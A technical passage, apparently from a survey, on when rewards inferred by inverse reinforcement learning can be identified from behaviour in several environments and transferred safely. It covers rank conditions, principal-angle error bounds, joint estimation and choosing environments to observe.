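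$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. The left-hand columns span the subspace of potential shaping in the first environment, and the right-hand columns span the one in the second. Each subspace has n dimensions, so the rank is 2n minus the dimension of their overlap. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put it, the overlap must contain only constants.

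The machine has two states and two actions, so we can check the condition by hand. With the rows for skipping above those for servicing, and the sound state first, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.4 & 0.6 & -0.4\\ -0.4 & 0.6 & -0.4 & 0.6\\ 0.2 & 0 & 0.4 & -0.2\\ -0.8 & 1 & -0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.4 & 0 & 0\\ -0.4 & 0.6 & 0 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0 & 0.2 & -0.2\\ -0.8 & 1 & 0.2 & -0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

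The arrow stands for subtracting the first two columns from the last two, which does not change the rank. The first two columns are independent. The last two are negatives of each other, so they add only one dimension. The rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, so the condition holds.

The table pairs the source with each of the other environments from the machine example.

| Second environment | Weeks serviced | Second equation | Rank | Reward identified up to a constant? |
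|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing half as effective | 27% | 0.2w − c = −1 | 3 | Yes |
| Source dynamics, γ = 0.9 | 82% | 0.45w − c = 1.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Wear more persistent, servicing less effective | 73% | 0.4w − c = 1 | 2 | No |

The last environment changes every transition probability, but observing behaviour in it only gives the first equation again. Its shaping subspace is the same as the source's, so it passed the earlier test for safe transfer but is useless as a second source.

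Cao and colleagues had already proved that two environments are enough if they are *value-distinguishing*, meaning that the equation (I − γ₁P¹ₐ)v₁ = (I − γ₂P²ₐ)v₂ can hold for every action only if v₁ or v₂ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same new reward, apart from trivial cases such as constants. Rolland and colleagues show that if either v₁ or v₂ is constant, the other must be too, so the value-distinguishing condition is equivalent to their rank condition. The rank is easier to check, and when the condition fails, its shortfall from 2n − 1 is the number of unknowns that remain besides the constant.

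If the discount factor stays the same and every state has at least one action with unchanged dynamics, any change to the reward that is still consistent with the behaviour in both environments must use the same potential v in both. That potential must satisfy (P¹ₐ − P²ₐ)v = 0 for every action a. Each state-action pair whose dynamics differ supplies one equation and so removes at most one unknown. The observer needs n − 1 independent equations.

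Small errors in estimated dynamics can change the matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety based on σ, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. It measures how far the matrix is from losing another rank. If the error in each transition matrix is at most ε in spectral norm, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition whenever σ exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. For the first pair in the table, σ is about 0.17, so the result holds if every estimated probability is within about 5 percentage points of the truth. Errors in the estimated policies can ruin transfer even when the rank condition holds, as the next section shows.

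### Two discount factors, or a deadline

In the second row of the table, the environments differ only in their discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can be identified up to a constant from behaviour under two discount factors and the same dynamics if and only if the stacked matrices Pₐ − P_J, with J as the reference action, have rank n − 1. The same condition determines whether a state-only reward can be identified from one environment, so the rule about linked states applies here too.

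The proof is short. A change that survives in both environments satisfies

$$v_1 - v_2 = P_a(\gamma_1v_1 - \gamma_2v_2) \quad\text{for every action } a$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so Pₐ − P_J must send γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ to zero for every action. If the rank is n − 1, only constants have this property. Then γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ and v₁ − v₂ are both constant. Since γ₁ ≠ γ₂, v₁ and v₂ are constant too.

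Cao and colleagues tried this on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. A reward fitted to behaviour under a discount factor of γ = 0.95 alone reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was far from the true reward. When they added behaviour under γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, with errors about ten times smaller. They also show that two discount factors are enough in a standard control problem where the state and action are numbers, the next state is a linear function of them plus noise, and the reward is quadratic, provided that the action shifts the average next state.

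Rolland and colleagues tested both kinds of variation. They generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, or 2 × 18 − 1, for all 100 random seeds. They then used a grid of 100 squares on which an agent can move up, down, left or right. The reward depended on the square, minus 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. With probability α, the agent landed on a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. They identified the reward up to a constant by observing demonstrators with α = 0.2 and α = 0.4, and also by keeping α fixed and varying the discount factor. The algorithm used the exact policies and dynamics in these experiments, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how well the method performs with limited data.

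Suitable demonstrators with different discount factors may be hard to find. They are often different people, who may want different things, and the observer rarely knows how much they discount the future. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors.

Behaviour before a deadline can identify the reward from a single environment, because the demonstrator's behaviour changes as time runs out while the reward stays the same. Suppose the machine's owner will scrap it on a known date, when its condition won't affect its value. A service in the final week has no later benefit, so the owner does one only 5% of the time, which gives c = 3. In every earlier week the owner services the machine 73% of the time, so 0.4w − 3 = 1 and w = 10. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a known deadline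 identifies, up to a constant, a reward that doesn't change over time if two conditions hold. First, from the starting state, the demonstrator must be able to end up in any state just before the deadline. Second, different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently varied amounts of time in each state. The observer must see many runs, because the policy can differ at every step.

### Three or more environments

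For m environments, the stacked matrix has m blocks of unknowns, and Rolland and colleagues' condition becomes that the matrix has rank mn − 1. Using more environments helps when each one changes only a little.

In the L/R example, a second environment where L leads to Y changes one action in one state, so it supplies one equation, which sets the potentials of X and Y equal. A third environment where L ends the process shows that this shared potential is zero. The potential on S changes the rewards for L and R by the same amount, so it can't affect the choice between them. It stays free until the observer sees an environment in which some action leads to S.

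Some environments reduce ambiguity about the reward more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first grid rules out every reward that unlimited feedback in the second would, plus some others. A reward taught in the first grid therefore works in both, while one taught in the second can fail in the first. A later section covers how to choose which environments to observe.

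### Variables the agent cannot influence

Some of the ambiguity can remain however many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable up to a constant if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, one whose next value depends only on its present value. Examples are wind, weather and market shocks. The result holds even if the variable affects everything else in the state and behaves differently in each environment.

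Suppose the commuter dislikes rainy days, whichever train they take. They can't change the weather, so this dislike lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and never affects a choice. In general, let g(e) be any addition to the reward that depends only on the exogenous variable e. In each environment we can find a potential that satisfies

$$\Phi(e) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(e')\mid e] = g(e)$$

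A solution always exists because I − γP is invertible for any transition matrix P. The average is the same for every action, so g is potential shaping in every environment. So if the variable has m possible values, at least m − 1 numbers remain unknown besides the constant.

The observer can still learn how the variable affects how actions compare. If rain makes waiting at the junction worse but has no effect on the direct train, the commuter's choices will differ between wet and dry days.

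The hidden part of the reward is not needed to find an optimal policy as long as the variable remains exogenous. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that when a reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part for everything else, an agent can ignore the exogenous part and still find an optimal policy. But the hidden part matters once the agent can influence the variable, as when the commuter considers moving to a drier city or a firm grows large enough to affect market prices. Researchers can sometimes fill it in from outside knowledge. In the earlier model of market entry, for example, the researcher knew that a firm that stays out earns nothing at any level of demand.

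### Testing one planned target

For one particular target, it is enough that all the rewards that fit the sources give the same policy there. For two sources and one target, Rolland and colleagues' test uses the matrix A from the rank condition and a larger matrix B, which has the following two rows of blocks for every action:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_a & I-\gamma_2P^2_a & 0\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_a & 0 & I-\gamma_3P^3_a\end{pmatrix}$$

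Transfer is guaranteed if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank} A = \operatorname{rank} B - n$$

Observing the two sources leaves 2n − rank A degrees of freedom in the reward, including the constant. Observing the target as well would leave 3n − rank B. When the condition holds, these counts are equal, so watching the demonstrator in the target would not rule out any more rewards. If the condition fails, some reward that fits both sources gives the wrong soft-optimal policy in the target. As with a single source, checking the condition requires only the dynamics and discount factors.

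In the L/R example, suppose the observer has seen L lead to X and to Y. The learned reward then transfers safely to a target where L leads to X or Y with equal probability, because X and Y must have the same potential. It doesn't transfer safely if L ends the process in the target, because the size of that potential is still unknown.

The test also shows when behaviour observed under two discount factors is enough to transfer the reward to a third. Rolland and colleagues prove that it is enough if the dynamics stay the same and the agent can take one particular action before or after any other without changing the probabilities of where it ends up. Without such an action, transfer can fail. In their counterexample with three states and two actions, A has rank 4 and B has rank 8, but transfer would require B to have rank 7.

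The test was tried on a windy version of the grid, where the wind pushes the agent one square further after each move and its direction is drawn at random every step. The state records the agent's square and the wind, which gives 400 states. Because the agent's actions don't affect the wind, no number of demonstrators identified the reward. Adding demonstrators who faced different wind distributions reduced the ambiguity, but only up to the fourth. At that point the test passed for other wind distributions, and an agent trained on the recovered reward in one of them learned the same policy as with the true reward.

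Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four comes from the number of wind directions. This is plausible because any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of four independent ones, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. In the same grid, two demonstrators with different discount factors were enough for transfer to a third discount factor, even though the grid's edges can make the order of moves matter.

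The earlier model of a firm's investment decisions gives a similar result when the observer doesn't know the reward's features. Its 400 states combine 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and productivity is exogenous. Observing two firms whose productivity varied by different amounts gave a rank of 552, but identification requires 799. This leaves 247 numbers unknown besides the constant, only 19 of which are unavoidable because productivity is exogenous. Some of the others remain because investment has the same effect on capital in both environments, so potentials that depend only on capital can't be ruled out either. Transfer to a third environment with much more variable productivity still passed the test, and the recovered reward predicted the firm's behaviour there.

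In both experiments, the target differed from the sources only in the exogenous variable. A windy grid with slippery ground would need a new test, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that only a reward known up to a constant is safe to transfer under every small change in the dynamics. Villin and colleagues bound the loss in unseen dynamics for rewards built from known features, but their bound includes a bias from any directions of the reward that the observed environments did not cover.

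### What has to stay the same

All these results assume that the reward is the same in every environment. Suppose the less effective service also costs the owner 1 instead of 3. Servicing is then better by 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and the owner services the machine in 73% of weeks, just as in the source. An observer who assumes a common reward solves 0.4w − c = 1 and 0.2w − c = 1, and gets w = 0 and c = −1. The rank condition holds and the fit is perfect, but this reward describes an owner who doesn't mind wear and enjoys servicing. If servicing stops working and costs 3 again, a planner with this reward will still service the machine every week, with a transfer loss of 15.

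Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no common reward exists and the equations have no solution. But the observer can't rely on this to reveal a mistake. When the rank condition holds, behaviour in two environments with n states and k actions must satisfy n(k − 2) + 1 independent conditions for a common reward to exist. With only two actions, there is one condition regardless of the number of states, so a false assumption can easily go unnoticed.

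Observing more environments than the rank condition requires lets the observer check a learned reward. Suppose the observer adds a third environment, where a service costs 3 and leaves a 10% chance of wear. The owner services the machine in 55% of weeks there, but the reward with w = 0 predicts 73%.

The reward must also be the same function of the state and action in every environment, which is not generally true if it depends on the next state. Suppose the owner pays a repair bill of 8 whenever an action leaves the machine worn. With γ = 0.8, this owner behaves exactly like one who loses 10 in each week the machine is worn, whatever the dynamics, because the two rewards differ by potential shaping. An observer who compares the source with the environment where servicing is half as effective therefore infers w = 10 and c = 3. If γ then rises to 0.9, an owner with the inferred reward would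 service the machine in 82% of weeks, but the owner with the repair bill still services it in 73%. More generally, an action with m possible outcomes can have m different rewards. Each environment gives only one equation for these rewards, so the observer needs at least m environments to determine them all.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that the environments could be a single environment that changes over time, with the same demonstrator adapting to it. A constant reward is more plausible in this case than across different people, although a person's tastes can change too. Whether the rank condition applies also depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. It still applies if a different strongly convex penalty replaces the entropy bonus, but not if the demonstrator is strictly optimal or makes mistakes at a fixed rate. For strictly optimal demonstrators, Cao and colleagues cite earlier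 work showing that observing behaviour in suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant.

When demonstrators have different but related rewards, the observer can model how the rewards are related instead of assuming they are the same. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate reward for each task, but assumes that every reward combines a few shared components. The demonstrations must cover enough combinations of tasks and states to separate these components. In the paper's experiments, pooling the tasks recovered the correct direction of change in the reward, even in states where single-task estimates reversed it. The method still requires the tasks to share a normalisation of the reward, and the paper tests it only in synthetic environments.

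## Estimating a transferable reward from limited data

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. From a finite record of behavior, the observer can tell only which rewards nearly fit, and a reward that nearly fits every demonstrator's behavior can still fail badly in another environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed this in 2024 with an example in which the learned reward is the exact negative of the true one.

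### A reversed reward that nearly fits

The example has two states, which we can call rich and poor, and two actions, "stay" and "go". The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in the rich state and 0 in the poor state, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In one source environment, the next state is poor with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that choosing "stay" in the poor state raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is small.

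Actions have no effect in the first environment, so the demonstrator takes each one half the time, and would do the same if the reward were reversed. In the second environment, only the choice in the poor state matters. With β = 0.01, the demonstrator chooses "stay" there 49.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% under the reversed reward. An observer would need about 200,000 choices from the poor state to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence. The rank condition still holds for any β above zero, because unlimited data would rule out the reversed reward.

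In a third environment, "stay" keeps a poor agent poor and "go" takes it to the rich state, which it never leaves. A soft-optimal agent with the reversed reward chooses "stay" in the poor state 96% of the time. The transfer loss, including the entropy bonus, is about 4.81. (The paper's formula puts the choice in the rich state, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The reported 4.81 matches the version described here.) In the source with β = 0.01, the demonstrator's behaviour falls only about 0.0001 short of the best possible under the reversed reward.

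### Measuring the difference between environments

In this example, the shaping subspaces of the two sources share only constants, as the rank condition requires, but they almost coincide. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how close the subspaces are with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension.

To find the first principal angle, take one vector from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible. The answer is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle between vectors that are perpendicular to the constants:

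$$\cos\theta_2 = \max\big\{\langle v, w\rangle : v \in U_1,\; w \in U_2,\; v, w \perp \mathbf{1},\; \lVert v\rVert = \lVert w\rVert = 1\big\}$$

Here U₁ and U₂ are the two shaping subspaces and **1** is the vector of ones. Further angles, up to the largest, θ_max, are defined the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ is above zero. In the example, θ₂ is 0.4° for β = 0.01 and 3.8° for β = 0.1.

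In the two-state problem, there are four rewards, which leaves a three-dimensional space once we ignore the constant. The rewards that fit one source exactly form a line in this space, and the lines for the two sources cross at the true reward. Limited data thicken each line into a tube, and the learned reward can be anywhere the tubes overlap. The overlap is small when the tubes cross at right angles, but long and thin when they are almost parallel, so the learned reward can then be far from the true one. If each tube has radius ε, the learned reward can be as far as ε/sin(θ₂/2) from the true one, ignoring constant factors. This expression equals 1.4ε when θ₂ is 90°, 11ε at 10° and 115ε at 1°.

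The machine example from earlier sections shows why the angle matters for data collection. Suppose the observer watches the machine's owner for 400 weeks in the source environment and 400 in a second one, and knows that the reward consists only of a loss w for each week the machine is worn and a loss c for each service. The true w is 10.

| Second environment | θ₂ | 1/sin(θ₂/2) | Standard error of w |
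|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing half as effective | 10.5° | 11 | 0.8 |
| Source dynamics, γ = 0.9 | 2.4° | 47 | 3.4 |
| Wear more persistent, servicing less effective | 0° | infinite | w cannot be estimated |

The first two choices of second environment both satisfy the rank condition. But if only γ changes, the observer needs about 7,400 weeks in each environment to estimate w as precisely as it would with 400 weeks when servicing becomes half as effective.

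### Two guarantees for approximate rewards

Suppose that in each source, the demonstrator's behaviour falls at most ε̂ short of the best possible under the learned reward. For two sources with the same discount factor, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that under any dynamics whatsoever,

$$\text{transfer loss} \le \frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

The constant C depends on λ, γ, the size of the problem and the range of possible rewards. With more than two sources, we can apply the bound to the pair with the largest θ₂, though it may then be much too pessimistic.

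With only one source, what matters is the largest principal angle between the source and the target. The guarantee becomes

$$\text{transfer loss} \le \max\Big(4C\,\hat\varepsilon,\; \frac{2D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}}{\eta}\Big)$$

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible, and η is another positive constant. More data reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the ambiguity that remains with a single source. If servicing the machine fails 2% of the time in the target, θ_max is 0.8°, compared with 10.5° if servicing becomes half as effective. The observer therefore wants a large angle between two sources, but a small one between a single source and its target.

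In practice, the bounds are far too loose to certify a reward. For the rich-and-poor example with rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's formula gives a C of about 10¹⁸. C grows exponentially as λ falls, because a nearly deterministic demonstrator rarely takes inferior actions. Replacing the usual entropy bonus with the Tsallis entropy removes the exponential growth, but C is still about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe these as worst-case results and leave open when the constants can be improved. The bounds' dependence on the angle θ₂ is more informative. For the machine, the factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 19 times larger when only γ changes than when servicing becomes half as effective, about the same as the ratio of 7,400 weeks to 400.

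The bounds also allow for demonstrators who are only approximately soft-optimal. If K demonstrators each deviate from the model by at most ε_mis, measured by the effect on their objective, ε̂ increases by 2Kε_mis. Collecting more demonstrations does not reduce this error, and a small angle between the sources magnifies it too.

### The gridworld test

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a 6 × 6 grid with four actions to test the effect of the angle. With probability β, wind pushed the agent one square further after its move. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and β was 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. For each setting, they generated between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator, each 100 steps long, and repeated the experiment with ten random rewards. They then used the learned rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind at full strength. The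 other had no wind, but each action moved the agent in a different direction from before, so that "right", for example, moved it down.

Stronger wind increased θ₂, brought the learned reward closer to the true one and reduced the transfer loss in both new environments. The effect was larger in the environment with reassigned actions. At small angles, the learned reward depended heavily on the algorithm's random initial reward. The picture of overlapping tubes predicts this, because many distant rewards fit almost equally well at such angles.

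The experiment also showed that learning an unrestricted reward can require many demonstrations, even in a grid with only 144 state-action pairs. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the method tries to match how often each demonstrator happened to visit each state and take each action. They suggest describing the reward with fewer parameters.

### How quickly the error shrinks

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for the algorithm in the gridworld test, ε̂ falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. For two demonstrators on a grid of this size, with rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the theorem guarantees an ε̂ of 0.01 with 95% confidence after about 25 million demonstrations from each. Guaranteeing 0.001 would take 100 times as many.

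In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a faster rate for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, in tasks of fixed length. Once there are enough demonstrations, the shortfall ε̂ falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so reducing it tenfold takes only ten times as many. The squared error in the feature weights falls at the same rate. If the dynamics are deterministic and the reward model is correct, this squared error is roughly λd/n, and they proved that no estimator can improve on that rate. With random dynamics the bound can be larger, and it is still unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

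These results concern the environment where the demonstrator acted, and they measure an error in the weights by how strongly it affects behaviour there. For the machine, raising w by 1 and c by 0.4 has no effect on behaviour in the source, so an error in that direction is measured as zero, even though it could ruin transfer. The theorem requires every direction to have some effect, but if one has very little, the observer may match the demonstrator closely while still being very unsure of the reward. So a fast rate in the source does not remove the need for a second environment that separates the candidate rewards.

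### Estimating the reward and the target policy together

The usual approach first estimates the reward from the source, then treats it as correct when choosing a policy for the target. Hao and colleagues (May 2026) compare this with solving both problems together. They assume that the observer has demonstrations from the source and recorded transitions from the target. The transitions can come from any policy. They remove the ambiguity in the reward by fixing the average reward of a chosen *anchor policy* in every state. The simplest anchor policy always takes the same action, such as giving no treatment. Both methods rely on these averages, and neither corrects them if they are wrong.

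To compare the methods, suppose the source problem reduces to the equation q = 2 + 0.8q. The solution is 10, but an algorithm stops at 9.5. Putting 9.5 into the right-hand side gives 9.6, which leaves a *residual* of 0.1. The two-step method carries the error of 0.5 into the target as if it were part of the reward. But dividing the residual by 1 − 0.8 gives the missing 0.5.

Hao and colleagues prove that solving the two problems together applies a similar correction automatically. Write q₁ and q₂ for the value functions in the source and target, and b₁ and b₂ for the residuals of their equations. Near the solution, the joint method in effect replaces b₂ with

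$$b_2(q_1,q_2) + (I-\Pi)(I-\gamma_1P_1)^{-1}\,b_1(q_1)$$

where P₁ describes the source dynamics under the anchor policy, and Π replaces each action's value with the average value under that policy. A small error Δ in q₁ changes b₂ by (I − Π)Δ. It also changes b₁ by −(I − γ₁P₁)Δ, so the second term changes by −(I − Π)Δ and the two effects cancel.

The correction cannot fix a wrong equation. If limited data led the observer to write q = 2.1 + 0.8q, the solution would be 10.5, with no residual to show that the equation was wrong. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment therefore affect both methods. If the observer can solve the estimated source equation exactly, there is no residual to correct, so the joint method loses this advantage. The joint method also requires solving a larger estimation problem, and Hao and colleagues do not claim that it is better for every dataset.

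### Results from simulated sepsis treatment

Hao and colleagues compared the methods on a simulator with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. The target dynamics differed only slightly from those of the source, with an average total variation distance of 0.015 between the next-state distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The discount factor rose from 0.95 to 0.975. The target records covered 25,000 episodes of 20 steps each. The table gives results averaged over 100 runs with 2,500 source episodes, for three values of λ in the target.

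| λ in target | Method | Transfer loss | Squared error, action values | Squared error, state values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Two-step | 0.171 | 5.41 | 83.4 |
| 0.05 | Joint | 0.168 | 3.17 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | Two-step | 0.0595 | 4.06 | 72.8 |
| 0.2 | Joint | 0.0570 | 1.02 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | Two-step | 0.0554 | 1.60 | 22.6 |
| 0.4 | Joint | 0.0546 | 0.59 | 2.9 |

The joint method reduced the error in state values by 87% to 92% compared with the two-step method, but reduced the transfer loss by only 1% to 4%. The two methods led to similar treatments, and at λ = 0.05, differences between the learned and optimal policies accounted for only about 0.016 of the error in state values under either method. Most of the two-step method's error came from estimating how good those treatments were. The joint method would therefore help much more here with predicting a policy's value than with choosing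 the policy. Its advantage shrank as the number of source episodes grew.

### Which states and actions the data must cover

Even a large number of demonstrations can cover some states and actions poorly. The error bounds of Hao and colleagues depend on the ratio of how often a state or action matters to how often it appears in the data. For example, if an agent will spend 5% of its time in a state in the target environment, but that state makes up only 0.1% of the source data, the ratio is 50.

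The joint method requires both the source and target records to cover the states and actions that the optimal target policy will use. The source records must also cover the states that the anchor policy would lead to in the source. The two-step guarantee requires the source records to cover whatever appears in the target records, and the target records to cover a range of policies between the optimal one and the one the method finds. Even under these conditions, the error bound for the target's action values shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

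Both methods also need the demonstrator to take the anchor actions often enough, because the estimate of every other reward depends on them. Hao and colleagues tried a version of the joint method that starts from the two-step solution and learns corrections to it. At λ = 0.05, its average error in source values was almost the same as the ordinary joint method's, but its squared error for the no-treatment action was 489 instead of 122. This explains why its squared error in the reward, mentioned in the first section, was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the ordinary joint method.

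Rare actions are a problem for any method that uses log π. After 1,000 visits to a state, the standard error of log π is about 0.03 for an action taken half the time, but 0.3 for one taken 1% of the time. For an action the demonstrator never took, the estimated log probability is minus infinity, so the observer has to impose a minimum probability. Hao and colleagues' main theorems assume the demonstrator's policy is known. When the observer must estimate it, their bound has an additional term, and the basic joint method does not remove this error.

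### Errors in the estimated dynamics

The rank and the principal angles also depend on estimated transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety for the rank condition and prove that the estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded transitions. For the machine, the margin is about 5 percentage points in each probability when servicing becomes half as effective, but about 1.3 points when only γ changes, which requires about 18 times as many transitions. If the error exceeds the margin, the reward may still be identifiable, because the true matrix may still satisfy the rank condition.

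Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a similar bound for the angles. With n states and k actions, the error in the sine of any principal angle is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(n/k) times the combined error in the two environments' dynamics. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 99, so a small estimated angle may be indistinguishable from zero.

### What to compute, and in which order

Only the last three steps need demonstrations.

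1. Estimate the dynamics of the sources and the target, with a margin of error for each probability.
2. Apply the rank test for the planned target, or the rank condition if the target is unknown. If the test fails even with accurate dynamics, the observer needs another environment or a further assumption about the reward.
3. Compute the principal angles. For each environment, stack the matrices I − γPₐ and find an orthonormal basis for the columns. If the columns of B₁ and B₂ are the two bases, the singular values of B₁ᵀB₂ are the cosines of the angles. For two sources, the second-largest singular value gives θ₂. For a single source and a target, the smallest gives θ_max. If θ₂ is small, a more distinctive source may be worth more than a longer record, and the next section covers how to choose one.
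4. Once the demonstrations are available, count how often each action appears in the states that the agent is likely to visit in the target. Check any anchor action first.
5. Estimate the reward. If target records are available and the source equations are too large to solve exactly, consider the joint method.
6. Repeat the estimate on resampled demonstrations and from different starting rewards, and find the best policy in the target each time. If the policies differ in ways that matter, the data have not settled the choice, however well each reward fits.

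## Choosing which environments to observe

A learner who can choose the environments may need far fewer of them. Amin and Singh (2016, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) start with the extreme case in which the learner can give the demonstrator any dynamics. They assume a strictly optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state, and a learner who sees the demonstrator's choice in every state. No experiment can reveal the reward's scale or a constant added to it, but the learner can recover everything else to within ε using a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states.

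### Bisecting the reward

A strictly optimal choice between two options shows only which is better, so the learner needs choices that halve the possibilities. To find the state with the highest reward, Amin and Singh put the states in pairs. In each state, one action keeps the demonstrator there and the other moves it to the partner state. The demonstrator settles in the better state of each pair, which eliminates half the candidates in one experiment. Similar elimination rounds find the state with the lowest reward.

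The learner then gives the best state a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. In every other state, the demonstrator chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If the demonstrator prefers a state to a 50% chance of the best one, that state's reward is at least 0.5, and the next experiment raises the chance to 75% for that state. With 1,000 states, about 20 experiments find the best and worst states, and seven more narrow every other reward to a range of less than 0.01. So few are enough because each experiment tests all the states at once.

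Most learners can choose only from a fixed set of environments. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. The learner keeps track of all rewards that fit the behaviour observed so far, and picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of them, whatever the demonstrator does there.

The greedy rule works well because an observation never rules out more rewards later than it would have earlier. So if the best strategy can guarantee some total reduction in volume over n experiments, some available environment must provide at least 1/n of the reduction still missing. The greedy rule gets at least that much each time, so it comes within ε of the best guarantee after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the initial volume.

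They tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid in which the learner could place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27 with greedy choice and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. Greedy choice reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. Learning from any single maze left an error above 5.

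### When someone else chooses the tasks

A household robot or a self-driving car can't usually choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that faces a series of tasks on behalf of one person. Each task has a known reward, such as completing a parallel park, and the person adds an unknown reward that is the same in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, this counts as a mistake, and the surprised person demonstrates the right behaviour.

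If the agent can choose the tasks, it can again use bisection. In each state, it offers a choice between staying and moving to a reference state, and adjusts the known task reward until the two options are equally good. This takes a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

When the tasks come from elsewhere, the agent keeps an ellipsoid of rewards that the person might have and acts optimally for the reward at its centre. A correction shows that the person's policy beats the agent's under the true reward, although it did not under the central one. The true reward must therefore lie in one particular half of the ellipsoid. The agent draws the smallest ellipsoid around that half and continues from its centre. Each correction shrinks the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))), where d is now the number of unknown reward weights, and no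 correction removes the rewards very close to the true one. It follows that

$$\text{number of mistakes} \le 2d(d+1)\,\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

even if an adversary picks every task. With 10 weights and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065.

An adversary can also force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). It asks about one weight at a time and sets the task reward so that, given what the agent knows, either answer is equally likely to be right. The agent is wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range of possible values for that weight. Going through all d weights causes about d/2 mistakes, and the adversary can repeat this about log(1/ε) times. A learner would choose the same bisecting questions, but here the agent has to guess before seeing the answer, and it learns about only one weight per task.

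The adversary can also stop the agent from ever learning the reward by repeating one task, but the agent can then copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could make the agent err again, its estimate of each weight must be within ε of the truth. A low mistake count in familiar tasks is weaker evidence that the agent has learned the reward, since it may not have met the tasks that would expose its errors.

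In practice, the person may demonstrate a single trajectory rather than a whole policy. In that case, Amin and colleagues have the person start from the state where the agent went wrong, because a trajectory from the usual start might never reach that state. Single trajectories are noisy, so the agent updates only after a batch of corrections, and the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

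Later work on a closely related problem adds up the losses instead of counting mistakes. In each round, the learner recommends an option, then sees the expert's choice from the same menu. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proved that the total expected loss can stay below a constant times √d over any number of rounds, which is the best possible dependence on d. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then achieved this with a fast, deterministic algorithm. Its total loss stays below 13√d when the weight vector and each option's vector have length at most 1. This bound allows infinitely many tiny errors, but no more than 13√d/ε errors larger than ε.

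These bounds require an expert whose choices are always the best available, or at least no worse than the learner's. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives a method that tolerates a suboptimal expert. Its total loss grows with the expert's errors and, slowly, with the number of rounds.

### Looking for environments where the estimate should fail

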